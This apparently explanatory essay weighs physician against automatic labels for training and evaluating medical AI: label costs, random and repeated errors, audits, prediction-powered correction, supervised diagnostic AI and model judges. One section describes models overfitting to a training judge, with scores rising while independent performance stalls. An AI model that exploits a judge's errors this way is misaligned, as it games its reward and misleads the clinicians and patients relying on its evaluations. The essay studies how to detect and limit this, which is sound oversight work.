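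Lyu and colleagues had less success with imitation in a pilot study. They trained a model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written with access to HealthBench's criteria. Scores rose on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on new ones. The answers covered only 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.1 had written each one to satisfy a particular rubric, so the model may have learned to satisfy those rubrics without getting better at medicine.

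## What a label costs and how much error it carries

Lyu and colleagues report that 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours on ClinAlign at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That averages about $2.16 and 5.4 minutes for each of the 7,034 examples, each of which has a preference label and a set of criteria.

Those 5.4 minutes covered three physicians' choices between the responses, plus at least one review and one audit of the criteria. Including repeat reviews, there were nearly 40,000 separate tasks, averaging 57 seconds each.

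This pace seems too fast for careful reading. Clinicians in MedArena compared answers that were typically about 4,000 characters long, and reading two of them at an ordinary pace takes five or six minutes. ClinAlign's responses may have been shorter, or the hours may cover only part of the work. If the hours cover only the reviews and audits, each review or audit took about two minutes. The physicians may also have skimmed, which could explain some of their split votes.

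Physicians' pay also varies widely between countries. The table shows the cost per example at ClinAlign's rate and at an assumed rate five times as high.

| Time per task | At $24 an hour | At $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 57 seconds (as billed) | $2.16 | $10.79 |
| 5 minutes | $11.36 | $56.80 |

With five minutes per task and the higher rate, the whole project would have cost about $400,000.

### The price of automatic labels

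The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A preference from a leading model costs less than a cent.

Three earlier projects give prices for both human and language-model labels on similar tasks. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated the cost of labelling pairs with people and with a model. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports paying $100 for about 50,000 comparisons from ChatGPT and $720 for human feedback, which included 2,000 comparisons from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives prices in yuan for labelling nine responses to one prompt, with three people judging each pair.

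| Project | Human labels | Model labels | Human price divided by model price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 each | $0.06 each | 11 |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | $0.36 each | $0.002 each | 180 |
| *HRLAIF* | about ¥150 per prompt | ¥0.32 per prompt | 470 |

The last ratio may be too low. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and at the stated ¥6.3 per pair the human labels would cost ¥227. The project also found that a modified procedure raised the overall accuracy of the model's labels by 9.75% for only ¥0.03 more per prompt.

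None of these projects paid for physicians. At 57 seconds per task and $24 an hour, one of ClinAlign's physicians cost about 38 cents a task, almost the same as a Mechanical Turk worker's comparison cost. That is another reason to doubt that physicians would cost so little elsewhere.

Ding and colleagues used sampled continuations to produce 197,000 training samples with step labels. This took 374.5 GPU hours, or about seven seconds per sample. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, each sample costs less than half a cent. But when they tested this kind of labelling on solutions people had already marked, ordinary sampled labels misplaced or missed the first error in 52% to 56% of cases. Their cleaning method lowered this to between 19% and 29%.

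### How many cheap labels replace an expert's?

If the errors are random, a developer can make up for them with more labels. Suppose an error-free labeller would prefer the first of two responses with probability $p$, and each recorded label has an independent chance $e$ of being reversed. The first response then wins with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

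$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors pull a preference towards 50% but never past it, as long as the error rate $e$ is below one half. If 30% of labels are wrong, a 90% preference becomes 66%. *ROPO* (2024) proves that plain DPO learns this weakened preference.

A weaker preference takes more labels to detect. With $n$ labels, the observed share typically misses $q$ by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ if $q$ is not too far from one half. For the lead to be $z$ times as large as this sampling error,

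$$n = \frac{z^2}{4\,(1-2e)^2\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

so errors multiply the number of labels needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$.

| Share of labels reversed | Labels needed to replace one error-free label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

If experts are wrong 10% of the time and an automatic method 30% of the time, it takes four automatic labels (6.25/1.5625) to match one expert label. At a cent each, the four cost 4 cents, compared with $2.16 for one label from ClinAlign's physicians. Matching an expert label with automatic ones would remain cheaper until about 47% of the automatic labels were wrong. If all errors were random, there would be little economic reason to pay clinicians for labels.

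Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for random errors. Its loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. On average, this equals the loss that error-free labels would have given.

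The result depends on several assumptions:

- Errors are independent and equally likely for every pair.
- The developer knows the error rate, or can estimate it well.
- The model has a simple mathematical form, roughly as if training changed only its last layer.
- The starting model's responses are varied enough to show what distinguishes good from bad.

The four-to-one rate also holds only if there are enough new pairs to label, because a model asked about the same pair four times will often make the same mistake each time.

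Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true ranking. They reversed about 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as plain DPO achieved on clean labels. The test suited the method because the researchers chose the error rate and removed pairs with nearly equal scores, where real labellers probably make most of their mistakes.

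### When more labels make the mistake firmer

Some errors repeat, so collecting more labels reinforces them. In the liver question, labels from the answer key always rank B above C. If clinicians agreed that C is better, another thousand labels from the key would further train the model to favor B.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that a person prefers a response and the probability that the AI labeller does, so even random reversals create bias. For example, they can lower a 90% probability to 66%. The damage is much worse when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of 50%, because training then teaches the wrong ranking.

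Here is an invented case with both kinds of error. One comparison in ten is like B and C, and the rest are ordinary. Experts make random slips 10% of the time on all comparisons. The automatic labeller slips 30% of the time, but on comparisons like B and C its usual choice is the wrong one, so it is right only when it slips. For simplicity, the model learns whichever ranking gets the most labels. These are the chances that it learns the right one:

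| Labels per comparison | Expert | Automatic, ordinary | Automatic, like B and C | Automatic, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 16% | 77% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% | 89% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% |

More automatic labels help with ordinary comparisons and hurt with the others. Overall accuracy can't rise above 90%, which one expert label per comparison already reaches. (Even on the ordinary comparisons, the exchange rate is nearer six to one than four to one, because the true preferences here are far from 50%.)

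Adding expert labels would not be a cheap fix, because it would take more than 500 of them to outweigh 1,000 automatic labels on comparisons like B and C. The corrected loss would not help either, since it assumes a single error rate below 50% for all pairs, and the rate here is 70%. A developer who knew about the problem would do better to stop using automatic labels for those comparisons.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but relatively unbiased, while synthetic ones are consistent but biased. This can only be a rough guide in medicine, because if most clinicians reward clear prose over sound reasoning, adding more clinicians will reinforce that bias.

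### Repeated errors in a medical answer key

MedCalc-Bench, the set of clinical calculations that Lin, Wu and Sun used for EHRMind, shows how such errors get into an answer key. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract values from patients' notes and Python scripts to turn those values into scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were wrong or impossible to compute.

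In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that no living patient could have. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one feature twice. A third question called for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. GPT-4's misreading might be an isolated error, but a faulty script can repeat its mistake for every patient it is used on.

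The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answers from the notes without seeing the original answers. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. The recomputed answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases, and the original answers matched in 10.

Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 physician-checked cases. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%.

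That 13.5-point gap is larger than a developer should generally expect, because the 50 cases came from those where the two keys disagreed most. On the 887 test questions with reliable recomputed answers, the scores were 62.6% and 71.4%, but the responses were graded against the recomputed key. On other medical tests the advantage was about one point. The experiment also had no copy trained on an equal number of random mistakes, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from repetition.

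Both keys were largely automatic, so the better one saved physicians a great deal of work. But its five runs per question all used Gemini, so a majority vote would not catch a scoring rule that the model consistently misapplied.

A separate audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), found and fixed more than 20 errors in the calculators themselves, ranging from wrong formulas to code that crashed.

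### Training on human and model preferences

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google ran the best-known direct comparison, which is now mostly of historical interest. They trained one model on human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2 Large, then asked people to judge the models' outputs.

| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
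| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (64% before training) | 76% | 88% |

People who directly compared summaries and helpful replies from the two trained models had no clear preference. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than human labels alone. However, these tasks required little specialist knowledge. Labelers did not need to know, for example, what an ALP of 200 means.

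Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, moved closer to clinical work. They collected 4,000 pairs of possible replies to patients, typically one from a real doctor and one from ChatGPT, and labelled them in three ways:

- GPT-4 chose the better reply.
- GPT-4 scored the replies against rules that people had derived from a flowchart of a medical consultation.
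- GPT-4 planned a consultation for the particular patient, chose the reply that fitted the plan, and wrote a better one if neither did.

After DPO training on each set, the models questioned simulated patients in 72 cases, and people marked the conversations against a checklist.

| Labels used in training | Key symptoms found | Right tests recommended | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
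| GPT-4's choice | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Flowchart rules | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| Plan for each patient | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

Training on GPT-4's direct choices improved diagnosis but made the model worse at finding symptoms. With a second base model, symptom-finding fell less, from 15.9% to 14.5%. GPT-4 tended to prefer ChatGPT's replies, which answered the patient but asked little, while the rules favoured the doctors' more active questioning. This looks like a repeated error, and more such labels would probably have made the model more passive.

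The best results did not require an expert to write rules, so the study only weakly supports expert labels as such. Those results seem to have come from making the labeller consider the whole consultation. The comparison is also uneven, because the planning method added new replies as well as new labels. Dou and colleagues did not train a model on physicians' own choices.

In a 2025 comparison in mathematics, automatic labels did slightly better than human ones. Ding and colleagues trained a reward model on cleaned automatic step labels, and it averaged 70.1% when choosing among eight solutions, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on PRM800K's human labels. In a small check of 60 errors, their model handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept or formula. They did not report this check for the model trained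 on human labels. B's confusion of two liver diseases is a conceptual error, so the same weakness could matter in medicine.

None of these experiments compared clinicians' preferences with automatic labels for the same medical explanations. The four-to-one exchange rate is therefore based on assumed error rates, and nobody has measured how often the two methods make the same mistake.

### Costs missing from the price per label

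Specialists' hourly pay does not include the cost of recruiting the right people, explaining the task and checking their work. ClinAlign's 111 physicians came from many fields, and Ye and colleagues matched each disputed calculation to a physician who knew that kind of score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimate omits training labellers, collecting several ratings per example, paying experts more than ordinary workers, and setting up the labelling model.

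Privacy can also raise the price of automatic labels. A hospital that wants labels for its own cases must remove identifying details or keep the records on its own computers. Keeping them there may rule out the cheapest commercial models. ClinAlign avoided much of this problem by using questions that people had typed into public chatbots. Dou and colleagues used real consultations from a Chinese website, but only after another project had removed personal details and rewritten the text with ChatGPT.

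Labels also go out of date. Ye and colleagues list differences between guideline versions as one source of uncertainty in MedCalc-Bench. If a laboratory lowered its upper limit for ALP from 260 to 150, A's statement that 200 is normal would become wrong, and so would every label that rewarded it. A developer who had stored a criterion could edit one line and rerun the judge, but one who had stored only "A is better than B" would have to find the affected pairs and ask clinicians to reread them.

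The largest omitted cost may be that of writing the answer key. Suppose a clinician needs an hour to write an exam question, settle its answer and check the explanation. At ClinAlign's rate of $24 an hour and with ten pairs per question, as in the GSM8K experiments, each automatic label would include $2.40 of expert work, slightly more than ClinAlign spent per example. Old licensing exams seem almost free to reuse because other people have already paid for them, but such exams may not exist for a rare disease, a new drug or a hospital's own procedures.

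## Organising clinician oversight of many explanations

Suppose a model has written 20,000 explanations and the hospital's clinicians have time to read 500. At five minutes each, reading 500 takes about 42 hours, and reading all 20,000 would take nearly 1,700. Programs can label the explanations the clinicians don't read, so the hospital has to decide which 500 they should read and how to get the most out of each reading.

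Clinicians could look for bad explanations by reading the most suspicious ones, but if they read only those, they would learn little about the rest. To measure how common bad explanations are, they could read a random sample, though they would spend most of that time on explanations that are fine.

### Sending doubtful cases to clinicians

Routing means using automatic signals to choose which cases a person reads. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 explanations are faulty, and automatic checks flag 2,000 explanations, of which 800 are faulty. Clinicians who read 400 flagged explanations would find about 160 faulty ones, compared with about 40 in 400 chosen at random. However, the other 1,200 faulty explanations (60%) are among the 18,000 unflagged ones, which the clinicians don't read.

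Disagreement between automatic labels is one useful signal. Response B in the liver question matches the answer key, but a checker that looks up the laboratory's limits would reject its first step, so a clinician should review it. Many disagreements are less informative. In the Qwen team's mathematics experiments, sampled continuations and a model judge placed the first error at the same step in only about 40% of solutions. At a similar rate of agreement, flagging every disagreement would send 12,000 explanations to people who can read 500, so the hospital needs to rank them.

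A judge's low confidence can also signal that an explanation needs a clinician's review. A program can collect eight verdicts from a judge on the same explanation and send it to a clinician if they split four to four. Zhang and colleagues use a similar test to choose training material for Med-TIV, keeping only explanations on which some of the verifier's eight verdicts are right and others wrong. Checking confidence this way misses any mistake that the judge repeats in all eight verdicts.

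The hospital should also weigh how much harm a fault could do. A 2% chance of a wrong insulin dose may deserve a clinician's time more than a 30% chance of a wrong remark about diet. If clinicians rate the two harms at 50 and 1, the expected harms are 1.0 and 0.3. Routing by harm also helps catch omissions, which automatic checkers often miss. For example, clinicians who read a fixed share of all explanations that recommend a new drug can notice that one never mentions allergies, even when the checker found no fault.

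A program can also learn the routing from data. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues collected both human and model labels for about 10,000 preference pairs. They trained a program to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two, then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. That mixture produced a better reward model than either human or model labels alone. Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels.

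That result comes from general chat, not from clinicians, and the best mixture was chosen by its benchmark score. A hospital would also need many cases with both kinds of label to learn such a rule. With 500 readings, it would probably do better to start with a simple ranking that clinicians can inspect.

### What a random audit can show

In a random audit, clinicians read cases that a program has drawn by lot. If they find faults in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ explanations, the 95% margin of error is about

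$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With 50 faults in 500 readings, the observed rate is 10% and the margin is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.4% and 12.6%. The size of the collection hardly affects the margin, so 500 readings would be almost as informative about two million explanations.

The formula fails when clinicians find no faults, because it gives a margin of zero. A better upper limit is the highest fault rate that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time. For 300 readings, solving $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ gives a rate of about 1%, so even after a clean audit, the 20,000 explanations could include about 200 faulty ones.

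Random audits are poor at finding rare faults. If one explanation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the collection has 20 such explanations, and an audit of 500 has a 61% chance of missing them all. Random audits also give imprecise error rates for small groups of patients. If 5% of the cases concern pregnant patients, the audit will include only about 25 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 12 points. The hospital can draw extra cases from the group, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

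Clinicians' mistakes also distort the audit's estimate of how many explanations are faulty. Suppose they catch 80% of faulty explanations and wrongly object to 3% of sound ones. If 10% of explanations are faulty, they will report 10.7%, which is close enough. If only 1% are faulty, they will report 3.8%, and most of the reported faults will be false alarms. Having a second clinician confirm each reported fault therefore becomes more important as the model improves.

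Including a few explanations with planted faults, such as a changed laboratory value, can show how often clinicians miss faults. Planted faults may be easier to spot than a model's own, so the measured miss rate is probably a little too low.

### Correcting many automatic labels with a few expert ones

A random audit ignores the automatic labels on the other 19,500 explanations. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed how to use such labels without assuming that they are accurate. Their method takes the judge's average over the large collection and corrects it by the error that experts find in a small random sample:

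$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the judge labels an explanation faulty and 0 if not, and $y$ is the clinician's verdict on the same scale. The first sum covers the $N$ explanations that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers the $n$ that a clinician has also read.

Suppose the 500 readings come out like this:

| | Judge: faulty | Judge: sound |
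|---|---|---|
| Clinician: faulty | 40 | 10 |
| Clinician: sound | 20 | 430 |

The clinicians find faults in 10% of these explanations and the judge in 12%, so the judge's rate is two points too high. The judge finds faults in 11.2% of the other 19,500. Subtracting the two points gives an estimate of 9.2%, with a margin of 2.2 points instead of 2.6.

This correction can backfire. A poor judge adds noise, and the estimate may end up less precise than the clinicians' readings alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore adds a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the judge counts, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. For a fault rate, the estimate becomes

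$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the clinicians' rate, $\bar{f}_N$ is the judge's rate on the unread explanations, and $\bar{f}_n$ is its rate on the ones clinicians read. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in this example is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 9.5%.

The gain depends on the judge. These are the margins for 500 readings and a fault rate of 10%:

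| Judge | Original method | With the best weight | Random readings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±2.6 | ±2.6 | 500 |
| Catches 80% of faults, objects to 4% of sound explanations | ±2.2 | ±1.9 | about 950 |
| Catches 50% of faults, objects to 15% of sound explanations | ±3.7 | ±2.5 | about 540 |

Even the good judge does not quite double the value of the clinicians' work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. A hospital that evaluates a leading model with an equally capable judge should therefore not expect 500 clinician readings to be worth more than 1,000 without the judge.

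*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method by ranking models on difficult question sets where only 5% of the questions had trusted labels. The method's uncertainty ranges contained the true value between 89% and 95% of the time. Its rankings had a correlation with the true ranking of 0.77 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition maths problems.

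PPI++ is never worse than expert labels alone when the sample is very large, but *No Free Lunch*, an exact analysis of its errors, shows that this guarantee fails for small samples. For $n$ readings that follow a bell curve, the judge's scores help only if their correlation with the experts' scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is about 0.05 for 500 readings, which almost any judge would pass, but 0.24 for 20 readings from one group of patients, which a weak judge might not.

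The expert sample also has to be random. If clinicians read only suspicious cases, the judge's errors on those cases may differ from its errors elsewhere, which would make the correction wrong. According to the 2026 ranking paper, most work in this area assumes that earlier results do not influence which cases experts label, though newer versions relax this assumption. A hospital can also use routed cases if it selects them at random with known probabilities. A case with a one in ten chance of selection then counts ten times.

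The corrected estimate is an average, so it can't be used to identify which of the unread explanations are faulty. To find those, the hospital needs a better judge, which expert labels can help provide. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a small number of human labels to adjust a judge's ratings statistically, without retraining the judge. The hospital has to keep some labels out of the adjustment so that it can test the adjusted judge fairly.

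### Physicians supervising a diagnostic AI

Clinicians could also read more explanations in the same hours if software made each reading quicker. However, a well-prepared draft could lead them to overlook its mistakes. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a physician-supervised version of Google's AMIE.

The system, called g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or any personal medical advice. It then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both along with the full transcript, and can edit any part of the note or message. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

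The trial used 60 invented cases played by actors. There were two comparison groups, one of early-career primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience supervised all the cases without knowing who or what had written each note, and other physicians rated the results.

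| Author of the note | Message approved | Leading diagnosis correct | Overall quality rated favourably | Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 93.3% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 80.0% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 93.3% | 63.3% | 43.3% | 16.7% |

(A model scored the leading diagnoses, and physicians judged overall quality.)

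Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation. The consultation time came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Supervising g-AMIE took slightly longer than supervising human clinicians, probably because its notes were wordier.

The last column is less encouraging. The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Raters judged the supervisors' decisions favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases. The most common problem was that the notes still lacked appropriate edits. Physician review evidently does not always improve a draft, particularly when the draft is already better than most physicians would write.

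Clinicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the justification for its list of possible diagnoses. That may be reasonable in a busy clinic, but a hospital that wants to oversee reasoning would lose the text it needs to check. It should keep both the original and edited notes and have another clinician compare a sample of them.

The physicians were new to this way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The study also had no group of physicians who supervised g-AMIE without seeing its proposed diagnosis, so the results cannot show whether the proposals drew physicians towards g-AMIE's mistakes.

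### Evidence, critiques and debate

Clinicians could check an explanation faster if the relevant evidence appeared beside each claim. AMIE's management plans link every recommendation to a passage in a clinical guideline. Palepu and colleagues had AMIE read about six guidelines for each case, and a guideline is typically 30 to 50 pages long, so a clinician without the links would have a lot to search. But a link can lead to the wrong passage, and links don't show when the explanation has left out an important point.

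A model can also write a critique for the clinician to consider. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw model-written critiques. Medical critiques carry an extra risk because model judges can produce criticisms that sound plausible but are factually wrong, as Zhang and colleagues warn in their Med-TIV paper. A clinician who trusts a false criticism may reject a sound explanation.

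In debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. For example, if one model defended B, its opponent could point out that 200 is below the limit.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with people who answered questions about stories they could not read. The debating models had the text and could quote from it. People answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The participants depended on the debaters for nearly all their information. A clinician with the patient's record open depends on them much less, so the benefit in a hospital could be much smaller. Debates also take time to read, so they make most sense for close decisions.

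A hospital can test any of these aids while using them. The clinician records a verdict on the explanation alone, then records another after seeing the critique or debate. A specialist checks some of the cases in which the verdict changed. If most changes were for the better, the aid is worth the time it takes to read. The hospital can also learn from a few dozen cases, rather than thousands, whether many changes were for the worse.

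### How far a model judge can replace experts

In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as often as another physician did, but it only had to decide whether a response met one written criterion, which is easier than making an overall judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such judgements when choosing between two proposals for AI safety research, where no answer key exists.

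Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether the discussion had helped, Baig and colleagues compared each pair's scores with those of the pair they had not spoken to. Among judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

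The final test contains 92 comparisons with clear score differences. Human researchers would agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the models' scores were within the range that chance could explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

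The test included so few comparisons that each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so it is weak evidence of which model judges best. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions. One reader objected in a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little computation and could not search the web. Both the people and the models might well judge better with more effort.

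These models are very capable at other work, so their results are a good reason not to assume that a stronger model will automatically be a better judge, although research proposals are very different from liver tests and a medical judge can look facts up. Hospitals can make the judge's task easier by asking narrow questions, such as whether an explanation describes the ALP as normal. They can then check the judge's answers against clinicians' own. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, aims to determine how many expert labels such a check needs, and gives clinical text as an example of where those labels are expensive.

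### Why training and evaluation need different judges

A judge's score reflects both the quality of a response and the judge's errors, so training on the score favours both good responses and responses the judge overrates. If quality and error are independent and vary by the same amount, and training selects responses that score two points above average, then on average one of those points comes from quality and the other from the judge's error.

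If the judge used for training also evaluates the result, it repeats its errors and measures an improvement of two points, where a judge with unrelated errors would measure one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's family likewise measured a much smaller loss of appropriateness than an unrelated judge did.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that, in the longer term, when models and evaluators keep adapting to each other, their scores can keep rising while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that, even without such a loop, relying on one judge favours that judge's preferred writing style.

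Using a judge from another company reduces the problem but does not remove it. Two models trained on much of the same text may share medical misconceptions and a bias toward long, orderly answers. The hospital therefore needs clinicians to evaluate some responses directly. It should also keep those evaluations out of training, because a model could otherwise improve on the audited cases without improving on the rest.

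### One arrangement for the 20,000 explanations

The hospital could divide its 500 readings as follows. These numbers are a starting point, and a hospital that expects rare but serious faults should move more readings from the audit to routed cases.

| Task | Amount | Who or what does it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check answers, steps, sources and criteria | All 20,000 | Programs and a training judge | Training labels and routing |
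| Score the explanations independently | All 20,000 | A judge from another company | Evaluation only |
| Random audit | 300 readings | One clinician per case | Evaluation only |
| Repeat part of the audit | 50 readings | A second clinician | Measuring agreement |
| Read routed cases | 110 readings | A clinician in the relevant specialty | Training |
| Settle disputes and test new criteria | 40 readings | Senior specialists | Both, with separate records |

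The hospital draws the 300 audit cases before anyone looks at the automatic labels. Clinicians read them with the patient's record, laboratory limits and guidelines open, but without seeing the judges' verdicts. They record whether each explanation is sound, which sentence is wrong if it isn't, and how much harm the fault could cause. If 10% of the explanations are faulty, the audit alone estimates the fault rate with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Combining the audit with an evaluation judge as good as the better one in the earlier example would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points.

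The same readings show how often the training judge is wrong, which matters more for training than the fault rate. The hospital should decide in advance what error rate it will accept from the judge. If the upper end of the estimated error rate is above that limit, the hospital should fix the judge or leave out the affected kinds of case before training on the labels.

To choose the 110 routed cases, a program ranks explanations by the chance of a fault multiplied by the possible harm. It reserves about 30 places for explanations on high-risk topics that passed every automatic check, because ordinary routing would never select them. Clinicians give their first verdict alone and can then open the evidence and a critique. They correct any fault they find, and each correction also provides a preference pair.

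If the two audit clinicians agree on 80% of the 50 repeated cases, they will disagree on ten. They first exchange short written reasons, which should clear up misreadings such as a missed laboratory limit. If they still disagree, a specialist reads the case. If the specialist finds a factual mistake, the correct verdict replaces the wrong one. If both views are medically defensible, the hospital records the disagreement rather than forcing a majority. It also keeps the original verdicts, because people sometimes give way to a confident colleague.

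Any of these events should prompt the clinicians to write or revise a criterion:

- Clinicians find the same uncovered fault in three audit cases. Three in 300 suggests about 200 in the whole collection.
- One explanation contains an uncovered fault that could seriously injure a patient.
- The training judge's scores rise while the independent judge's scores stay level or fall.
- A guideline, drug warning or laboratory limit changes.

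A clinician drafts the criterion, and the training judge applies it to all 20,000 explanations. Specialists then read 20 randomly chosen cases from those newly flagged, using 20 of the reserved readings. If they find fewer than, say, 15 faulty, the clinician rewrites the criterion. Otherwise, the hospital updates the affected labels and retrains the model. Any audit case that inspired the criterion has now influenced training, so the hospital draws a new random sample for the next audit.
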